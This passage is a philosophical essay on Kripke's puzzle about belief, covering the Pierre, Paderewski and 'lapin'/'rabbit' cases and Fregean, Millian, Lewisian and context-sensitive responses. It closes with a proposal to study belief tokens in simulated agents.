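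A descriptivist could instead replace "England" and "Angleterre" with descriptions too. These will probably contain further names that also need descriptions, so the analysis has to end in properties that we can specify without names or words for natural kinds. Kripke sees no good reason to think that we can reach such properties, or that they would still single out one city. Russell's theory of knowledge would supply such properties, since it holds that all our words refer in the end to things with which we are immediately acquainted. But Kripke objects that nobody would then speak a language that anyone else could understand.

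Another suggestion is that the sense of a name includes the name itself, so that Pierre thinks of London as the city called "Londres" and, separately, as the city called "London". Kripke compares a similar proposal about "Cicero" and "Tully" to the case of "alienist", an old word for a psychiatrist. Anyone who understands quotation marks knows that alienists are called "alienists", even without knowing what the word means, but it takes some knowledge of English to know that psychiatrists are called "alienists". Nobody concludes from this difference that "alienist" and "psychiatrist" have different meanings.

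### Rabbits and lapins

If we cannot use identifying properties to decide when we may translate a name, a strict Fregean might forbid translating names altogether. Replacing "Londres" with some better French word for "London" would not help, since Pierre could fail to connect that word with "London" just as easily. We would have to say "Pierre believes that Londres is pretty", which is only partly English. Kripke admits some precedent for this, since we already leave most people's names untranslated.

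But the ban on translating names would have to cover other words too. Pierre is not a zoologist, and he has seen different animals called "lapins" in France and "rabbits" in England. For all he knows, they belong to two similar species, so he might accept a French sentence about "lapins" and reject its English translation. The same could happen with "hêtre" and "beech". Hilary Putnam, who stressed this extension of the puzzle when Kripke first presented it, said that he could not tell a beech from an elm, though he used both words with their ordinary meanings. The puzzle can also arise within one language, since an English speaker can learn "furze" and "gorse" separately and never realise that they are the same shrub. So to avoid the paradox we would also have to stop translating "lapin" as "rabbit", and Kripke thinks such a reform is too drastic to be credible.

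He does not extend the point to every word. At first he assumes that a bilingual who reflects enough must conclude that "médecin" and "doctor" apply to the same people. In a note he is less sure. He imagines that Pierre believes the air affects the human body differently in the two countries, so that whatever feels hot in one feels cold in the other. Pierre might then say "C'est chaud" and "This is cold" of the same thing without contradicting himself.

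The best reply is that a Fregean can avoid a general ban on translation by taking more care only with people who know both "lapin" and "rabbit" and have not connected them. For people who know only one of the words, we can go on translating "lapin" as "rabbit". But before Pierre learned English, we could report his beliefs about "lapins" in the ordinary way, and his French has not changed since. A strict Fregean must explain how learning a second language made the translation wrong. Tolerant Fregeans avoid this objection because they never said the translation was wrong.

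### Peter and Paderewski

Kripke's last case involves no translation. Peter hears of a famous pianist named Paderewski and assents to "Paderewski had musical talent". Later, among different people, he hears of a Polish nationalist leader and prime minister of that name. Peter has a low opinion of politicians' musical abilities, so he decides that there were two Paderewskis and also assents to "Paderewski had no musical talent". In fact there was only one, Ignacy Jan Paderewski. By the disquotation principle alone, Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent and believes that he had none.

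If each name has a single sense, Peter has accepted a thought and its negation, which is a serious problem for Fregeans. They usually reply that he has two names that happen to sound alike. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares him with someone who has heard of Socrates the philosopher and Socrates the Brazilian footballer. If you asked this person whether Socrates was a chain-smoker, he would ask which one you meant. Similarly, we can say that Peter believes that Paderewski the pianist had musical talent and that Paderewski the statesman had none. If anyone asks what he believes about Paderewski, we can ask them to be more specific.

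The comparison is imperfect because there were two Socrateses and only one Paderewski. His name is not ambiguous in our language, though it may be in Peter's. Kripke anticipated the suggestion that Peter speaks a slightly different dialect, and replied that the puzzle then concerns whether we may translate that dialect into ours word for word. We could certainly do so before Peter heard of the statesman, when he was like anyone else who knew only about the music. If we ignore this history, his later remarks are just as easy to translate. Kaplan likewise took Peter's case to show that the question of when two sentences have the same form isn't trivial.

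The Fregean reply therefore works better as an account of what Peter thinks than of what we may say about him. If we add "the pianist" or "the statesman", we know which of his thoughts we are reporting. But someone who has only heard Peter talk about music, and doesn't know about his confusion, will say that he believes that Paderewski had musical talent, without adding either phrase. If that report and the corresponding one from his political friends are both true, a Fregean has to be a tolerant one.

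Kit Fine reaches a similar result without senses. He accepts each of the two reports by itself but refuses to join them with "and". We treat two uses of "Paderewski" in one report as obviously standing for the same man. Peter does not, so the combined report makes him look unreflective. Fregeans can accept the combined report if the context makes clear that each half concerns a different way of thinking of Paderewski.

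### Whose sense?

In these cases the believer's private senses explain his behaviour, but the reports are in a public language, so a strict Fregean cannot report Jones's beliefs about Cicero and Tully in Jones's own words. Kripke allows two ways round this. We can say that "I believe that Cicero was bald but Tully was not" is true in Jones's idiolect. We could also find out which senses Jones attaches to the names, coin names "X" and "Y" with those senses, and say that Jones believes that X was bald and that Y was not. But only someone who already accepts that names have senses could understand the second method, so it will not persuade a Millian.

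The Fregean answer also makes it hard to say that many people are unaware that Cicero is Tully. On this view, the names have different senses for different speakers, so there is no single thought that the rest of us know and these people do not. Someone who said so and for whom both names meant "the author of *De Fato*" would be saying, absurdly, that many people do not know that this author is identical with himself.

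These difficulties would disappear if names had public senses, the same for everyone who speaks the language. But if "Londres" and "London" have the same public sense, Pierre has accepted a thought and its negation, which is the original puzzle. If they have different public senses, the standard translation of "Londres" as "London" is wrong, for Marie as well as for Pierre.

Public senses are also hard to find. Kripke knows of none that would distinguish "Cicero" from "Tully". The best candidate for a pair of names that differ in public sense is "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", which name Venus as seen in the evening and in the morning, but he has doubts even here. If a parent who knows that they are the same planet points to it at dawn and tells a child, "That is called 'Hesperus'," it is not clear that the child has learned the wrong meaning. By contrast, a parent who says that creatures with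 kidneys are called "cordates" has definitely taught the child the wrong meaning, since the word means creatures with hearts, even if the same animals have both.

Frances raises a related doubt about whether senses affect the truth of belief reports. The standard argument that they do relies on disquotation and on the principle that rational people do not hold contradictory beliefs, and Peter's case seems to show that at least one of these is false. A Fregean can answer that the case shows this only if Peter's two beliefs contradict each other. If the beliefs contain different senses, both principles can stand, so long as we use disquotation to identify what Peter believes from what his words mean in his own idiolect. This is a good reason to believe in senses, but it concerns what Peter believes and shows little about the truth of a report in someone else's words.

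### Senses without descriptions

Kripke's case of the identical descriptions refutes Fregeans only if senses are descriptions, and Frege had another way of telling senses apart. Two sentences express different thoughts if a rational person who understands both could accept one while doubting the other. By this test "Londres est jolie" and "London is pretty" express different thoughts for Pierre, whatever descriptions he associates with the names. The same goes for his sentences about lapins and rabbits. In Peter's case we have to apply the test to two uses of a single sentence, one in a conversation about music and one in a conversation about politics, and it gives the same result. On the question whether a Fregean should find such cases troubling, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers its readers to Taschek (1988), in *Would a Fregean be Puzzled by Pierre?*

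The test shows that Pierre has two senses but not what they are. On Forbes's account, as Crimmins describes it, we organise our information about things in mental files, or dossiers, and use names as their labels. A speaker who uses a name thinks of its bearer, in effect, as "the subject of this dossier". Pierre has two dossiers with different labels, and both are about London because of how he got the information in them, whether or not it is correct. Peter has two dossiers on Paderewski with the same label. Two dossiers can contain exactly the same information, so the case of the two capitals is no longer surprising.

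Critics question whether such senses explain anything. If the subject of a dossier is simply whatever its label refers to, we cannot use the dossier to explain what the name refers to. If the subject is the main source of the information in the dossier, we might as well say that the name refers to that source and leave senses out. Crimmins thinks that dossiers do everything Forbes needs senses for, and that calling the theory Fregean is unhelpful. A Fregean might not mind this much, since Pierre would still have two ways of thinking of London, and which one he used would still affect whether a report about him was true.

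Shared beliefs are harder to explain. A dossier belongs to one person, so on this theory two people can never attach the same sense to a name. A strict Fregean who accepts this would have to give up nearly every report that uses a name to describe someone else's belief, which is why Forbes needs linguistic counterparts. Crimmins argues that they don't cover every case. Suppose Lois has met Superman in both of his guises but has not yet learned either name. We can still truly say that she believes that Clark is in the building and does not believe that Superman is, though no words of hers correspond to our names. Forbes also suggests that if the speaker and the believer each have one dossier on someone, the speaker may report the belief using any of his own names for that person. But such a speaker could then truly say that Bill, who has heard of Superman but never of Clark Kent, believes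 that Superman is Clark Kent. Crimmins would instead let speakers indicate the relevant way of thinking by any means their listeners can follow.

Frege's test compares thoughts only within a single mind, so it can show that Pierre's two thoughts differ but not whether Marie shares either of them. Suppose Marie visits London and says it is pretty, and one of Pierre's neighbours says it is not. They plainly disagree. Yet if each of them has a private way of thinking of the city, their thoughts are as consistent with each other as Pierre's two thoughts are. A Fregean can say that they disagree because they are talking about the same city and cannot both be right, but in that sense Pierre also disagrees with himself.

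## What the case shows about attributing beliefs to agents

Pierre sees no difficulty, since he thinks he has given his opinion of two cities. The difficulty begins when somebody who knows there is only one city tries to report both opinions. Keith Donnellan argued in 1989, as Kemmerling (2006) notes, that the puzzle is about our common concept of belief. Graeme Forbes, whose 1994 reply to Donnellan is listed in a bibliography at The Logic Museum, holds that the puzzle concerns only the problems other people have in describing a confused person.

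We apply the concept of belief to other people mainly by reporting what they believe. If our rules for making these reports lead to opposite verdicts on Pierre, then we don't fully know what it takes to believe that London is pretty, which favours Donnellan's view. Forbes's view gains support if we can explain everything about Pierre's state of mind without deciding which reports are true.

In *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation*, Laurence Goldstein blames Pierre and draws what he considers an elementary lesson, that Pierre, his neighbours and the rest of us should form our beliefs more carefully. Pierre did judge all of London by one district. But in Kripke's variation he withholds judgement in English because he has seen only that district, and we still contradict ourselves when we report what he believes.

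### Two cities in Pierre's world

David Lewis asked what the world would have to be like for Pierre to be right about everything. Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, accepts that Pierre believes that London is pretty, that he believes that London is not pretty, and that he is not inconsistent. Together these claims refute a simple analysis of belief reports, which has three parts:

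- "Pierre believes that London is pretty" ascribes to him a belief in the proposition that "London is pretty" expresses.
- That proposition is true at exactly those possible worlds (complete ways things might have been) where London is pretty.
- Beliefs are inconsistent if there is no possible world where they are all true.

No world contains a London that is both pretty and not pretty, so on this analysis Pierre is inconsistent.

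To find the faulty part, Lewis describes a world that fits Pierre's beliefs. In this world the people of Bristol have recently beautified their city and renamed it in honour of Sir Ogdred Londer. The French call it "Londres", and everything they say in its praise is true. London has decayed until only the slums remain, and the French have no reason to mention it. Pierre hears about the beautiful city and later ends up in the ugly one. His experiences are the same as in Kripke's story. If you showed him round this world and told him it was the real one, he would find nothing that conflicted with his beliefs.

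Pierre's outlook is therefore consistent. But London is ugly in the Bristol world, so the proposition expressed by "London is pretty" is false there. Pierre does not believe this proposition, since everything he believes is true in that world. In another world that fits his beliefs, the ugly city is a run-down Manchester renamed "London", and the real London does not exist. The propositions expressed by "London is pretty" and "London is not pretty" are both false in that world, so Pierre believes neither.

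The title of the paper refers to these propositions and does not deny the reports. Lewis holds that "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true. He gives up the first part of the analysis, which says that the words after "that" express the proposition Pierre believes. Pierre's belief is about whatever plays a certain role for him, and London happens to play that role. Pierre doesn't know what it is to be London in every possible world, so he cannot infer the proposition about London itself from his belief. Lewis does not say what the report means instead or offer a solution to the puzzle.

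An objector might insist that a de dicto report, by definition, gives the proposition believed, and that Kripke was asking about de dicto belief. Lewis replies that Kripke may either stipulate how to analyse the reports or appeal to our sense that they are true, but not both. It is safer to say only that the reports are not de re, and Lewis supports this with a case where there is nobody for the beliefs to be about. Pierre hears in France that Père Noël brings presents to all the children, and in England that Father Christmas brings them only to the good ones, so he concludes that good children get presents from both.

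Another objection is that the Bristol world does not fit Pierre's beliefs, since he believes that London is pretty and in that world it is not. Lewis answers with a dilemma. If the content of a belief depends only on what is in the believer's head, the Bristol world does fit. If the content also depends on the believer's relations to things outside it, the objection may succeed, but then the puzzle disappears, because logical skill need not help Pierre with trouble that lies partly outside his head. A Millian such as Salmon can accept the second option. Lewis prefers the inner conception because he has accepted that Pierre is consistent. He adds that someone on a distant planet could be exactly like Pierre inwardly but not believe that London is pretty, having had no contact with our London. So the truth of the report that Pierre believes London is pretty depends partly on his surroundings,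 and we go wrong if we infer the contents of his mind directly from it.

### One sentence in two conversations

Mark Crimmins and John Perry proposed that a belief report concerns a particular notion in the believer's mind, though no word in the report stands for it. Similarly, "It's raining" usually concerns a place that the speaker does not mention. Pierre has two notions of London, one formed from what he heard in France and one formed by living in London.

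Suppose two English people who knew Pierre in France are wondering which of their French friends would enjoy visiting London. One says, "Pierre believes that London is pretty." They are talking about the opinions he has always expressed in French, so the report concerns his French notion of London, and it is true. On the same day, his London neighbours are looking for someone to show visitors round the city. One suggests Pierre, saying that he believes that London is pretty. This report concerns the notion he formed in England, and it is false.

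Mark Richard reached the same verdicts without appealing to unspoken notions. On his theory, the word "believes" is sensitive to context. Each conversation restricts which of the believer's representations the reporter's words may stand for. A report is true if, within those restrictions, the sentence after "that" can stand for something the believer accepts. "London" may stand only for the representation that Pierre expresses as "Londres" when the old friends are talking, but it may not stand for that representation when the neighbours are talking.

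Some philosophers prefer Richard's theory because they hold that every part of a sentence's meaning must come from a word or structure in it. Otherwise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it is hard to separate what a sentence means from what a speaker conveys with it. In the right setting, you could use "2+2=4" to let someone know that you are going to the shop, but the sentence doesn't mean that.

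On either theory, as on Forbes's, the contradiction in our description of Pierre comes from a change of context, because his French words lead us to talk about one notion and his English words about another.

Kripke wanted a yes-or-no answer to the question of whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. If someone who knows the whole story asks this, and nothing in the conversation favours either of Pierre's notions of London, a context theorist can say that the question is incomplete and ask which notion is meant. Kripke would point out that we answer such questions about Marie without hesitation. But Marie has only one notion of London, so there is no need to ask which one is meant.

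This is a reasonable way to refuse a yes or no, but it is less convincing as an account of what people mean when they ask the question. Someone who asks over the phone whether it is raining knows that the answer depends on the place, but people who ask what Pierre believes about London do not usually think they have left anything out. In *À Propos de Pierre, Does He . . . or Doesn't He?*, Salmón (2023) at least gives them an answer, which is still that Pierre has both beliefs.

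The context theories also have trouble when the reporter is confused. In an example of Richard's, Sally is talking to Bill on the phone when she sees a steamroller heading for a phone booth. She does not realise that the man in the booth is Bill. She would say "I believe that he is in danger", but she would not say to Bill "I believe that you are in danger". She waves at the booth. Bill tells her that a woman is waving at him and believes that he is in danger, and Sally agrees, "The person waving at you believes that you are in danger." That report seems true, while "I believe that you are in danger" seems false, even though both are about Sally and have the same words after "that".

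Richard holds that the context changes between the two reports. But Sally thinks she is having a single conversation and is not aware of any change. A change of context is more plausible in Pierre's case, because we know about his mistake when we report his beliefs.

### How much does assent show?

So far we have assumed that Pierre's words show what he believes. Jacobson-Horowitz (2005) explains in *Disquotation and Proper Names* that Robert Brandom finds two claims in Kripke's disquotation principle. The first is that sincere assent is very strong evidence of belief. The second is that we may report the belief by repeating the believer's words after "that". Brandom accepts the first claim but thinks the second can fail when the words include names.

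Jacobson-Horowitz complains that Brandom explains only how Pierre missed that Londres is London, not why repeating his words should fail. An example of Brian Loar's explains this better. In it, Pierre likes what he sees in England and assents to both "London is pretty" and "Londres est jolie". Loar holds that Pierre then has two beliefs, as different in content as the beliefs that Paris is pretty and that Rio is pretty. Yet we would report both of Pierre's beliefs in the same words. Jacobson-Horowitz concludes that we should never apply the principle about repeating words to sentences with names. That seems too strong, since we report Marie's beliefs this way all the time and nobody misunderstands us.

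J. G. Moore argued in 1999 that applying the disquotation principle requires attention to context and cannot be done mechanically. He doubted that any version of it could be "at once precise, theoretically useful, and also non-controversially true". Kemmerling agrees, and argues that Pierre's assent does not justify us in ascribing either belief to him. He restricts the principle to circumstances that are normal overall. We understand a similar condition when someone says that ripe lemons are yellow, so painting a lemon blue does not refute them.

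Pierre's circumstances are abnormal because he is disposed to assent to one sentence that normally expresses a certain belief and to another that normally expresses the lack of it. Kemmerling argues that once we know this about someone, neither assent is enough to establish what he believes. Pierre's neighbours know nothing about his French, so they are justified in concluding that he believes London is not pretty. If they found out about it, they would presumably ask him what he really thinks.

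Kemmerling thinks that Kripke's story does not settle whether Pierre has either belief, but sees some reason to think he has neither. A speaker of English has no better way to express the belief that London is not pretty than to assent to "London is not pretty". If even this does not express the belief in Pierre's case, the simplest explanation is that he does not have it. He has also lost, without noticing, the belief he had in France. Kemmerling also rejects Kripke's claim that the electric shock could not give Pierre a new belief. The shock would destroy his disposition to assent to "Londres est jolie", and that disposition was what had stopped his English words from expressing a new belief.

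This position is consistent, but it makes beliefs surprisingly easy to lose. Pierre can still discuss Londres with his French friends, and he has learned nothing he would count as a reason to change his mind about it. Kemmerling's amendment also makes no difference to Loar's version of the story, because Pierre's two assents do not conflict there. The amended principle therefore lets us report what he believes in the usual way, and we still describe what may be two beliefs as one.

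Moya and Grimaltos (2013) also loosen the connection between assent and belief. They hold that someone can consider a proposition true without properly believing it, and that a belief's content can differ from the conventional meaning of the sentence the believer uses to express it.

Amending the disquotation principle will not be enough if the puzzle can arise without it. David Sosa tried to show in 1996 that it can, but according to Kemmerling, Moore gives reasons to doubt that Sosa succeeded. Kemmerling grants that his own argument does not cover cases where the puzzle arises without the principle. One way to look for such cases is to ignore what Pierre says he believes and watch what he does.

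### A ticket to "Londres"

Suppose that Pierre, still living in London, wants to spend his holiday in a pretty city. A friend in Paris writes to him in French and offers him a free train ticket from Paris to Londres. Pierre gladly accepts and crosses the Channel to catch the train, not realising that it will take him back to London. The same week, a neighbour offers him, in English, a free stay at a hotel in central London, and he declines because he thinks London is ugly.

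If we knew only that Pierre believes that London is pretty, we would expect him to accept both offers. If we knew only that he believes that London is not pretty, we would expect him to refuse both. If we take both reports as true, we can't tell what he will do. Adding that he believes he lives in London doesn't help, since people don't travel to Paris to reach a city they are already in.

To predict what Pierre will do, we need to know which opinion he associates with which name, and which name the offer will use. We also need to know that he takes Londres and London to be different places, and so does not think he is already in Londres. The bare reports omit all of this. If someone had offered him the same ticket in English, as a ticket to "London", he would have refused it.

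Pierre's behaviour can also produce the puzzle by itself. Suppose he never says what he thinks of London under either name. We might still conclude that he believes London is pretty, because he goes to so much trouble to get there, and that he believes it is not pretty, because he is so keen to leave. We would reach these conclusions without the disquotation principle, since he has assented to neither "Londres est jolie" nor "London is not pretty". But behaviour is weaker evidence than assent, and Pierre might have had other reasons for going and for wanting to leave.

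Millians can explain what Pierre does, but they have to mention more than the propositions he believes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Braun's reply to a similar case, in which Lex Luthor believes that he should hide if Superman is nearby. Lex sees Clark Kent nearby and does not hide, although on the Millian view he now believes that Superman is nearby. Braun holds that generalisations about what people do are true only other things being equal, and that they are not equal when someone takes the same proposition in two ways that do not match. This gives the right result for both Lex and Pierre. But Braun admits that he sees no other need to qualify the rule that people should draw the obvious conclusion from their beliefs, so the restriction looks slightly ad hoc.

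Context theories are better at explaining Pierre's choice afterwards than at predicting it. Once he has accepted the ticket, we can say that he took it because he believes that London is pretty, and the mention of the ticket makes clear which of his notions of London we mean. To predict his choice, we would have to find out how the offer will reach him and include that in our description. As Goldstein says, a faithful report of someone's belief cannot always be concise.

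### Desires, intentions and animals

Pierre's holiday plans involve desires and intentions as well as beliefs, and McGinn argues in *A Puzzle about Desire (and Intention etc.)* that the puzzle applies to all three. Pierre might read a French book that mainly describes Kensington and an English one that mainly describes Hackney, and so want to visit London and also want not to visit it. This example is not very troubling by itself, because sensible people often have mixed desires. Intentions make a better case. Nobody who is thinking clearly intends both to visit London and not to visit it, but we would have to describe Pierre this way if he accepted the ticket and swore to his neighbours that he would never set foot in London again.

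McGinn also thinks that the puzzle does not require language. Someone could like a city after walking through one district, dislike it after walking through another the next day, and never realise that it was the same city or say anything about it. A creature without language could do the same. McGinn extends the puzzle to perception as well. An animal sees a predator, which looks dangerous, and also sees the predator's reflection in water, where it looks harmless because it seems to be drowning. The same predator then seems to the animal both dangerous and not dangerous, perhaps before the animal has formed any belief.

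The animal has two conflicting representations of the same predator, and whether it runs may depend on which one it acts on. It is less clear that this is Kripke's puzzle. We can say of the predator that it seems dangerous to the animal when seen directly and harmless when seen in the water. These reports are de re, the kind that Kripke set aside. In Pierre's case, the usual translation of "Londres" leads us to use the same English name in both reports. The animal has no words for us to translate, so nothing forces us to use the same term for the predator in both reports.

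### Belief tokens in simulated agents

In *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science* (2024), Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues apply the puzzle to artificial agents. They propose building simulated agents that perceive and act in virtual worlds, so that researchers can inspect both the agents' representations and the things they represent. They think we should then keep track of belief tokens, the particular representations in one agent's mind, instead of asking whether the agent has a certain type of belief. Many people might share a type of belief, such as the belief that London is ugly.

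Oved and colleagues illustrate this with Abby, a simulated toddler who hears coyotes howling outside her grandmother's house at night. She opens a mental file for whatever is making the noise, which she thinks of as a mean monster. The next day she sees coyotes at a zoo, takes them for a sweet kind of dog, and opens another file. Like Pierre, she has two representations of one thing. Oved and colleagues see no point in deciding whether she believes that coyotes are monsters or that they are sweet. They would rather run the simulation and observe how she gets on with the animals and with other people, and how her files change as she learns more. The paper describes these scenarios but reports no results from running them.

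A record of Abby's files would supply the kind of information we needed to predict what Pierre would do with his ticket. But it would not answer Kripke's question, and neither did talk of "the city he calls 'Londres'". Oved and colleagues accept this because they think such questions are not worth answering.

Outside a simulation, we cannot inspect anyone's files and often want to say that two people agree, so it would be hard to give up these questions. Later in the story, Granny goes to Paris and tells a woman named Carol that she saw a coyote at the desert zoo. Carol has never heard of coyotes, so she opens a file and records only the name and that such things are found in the desert. We would naturally say that Carol has learned something about coyotes that Granny already knew. But if we may speak only of tokens, Carol has one and Granny has another, and there is nothing they both believe.
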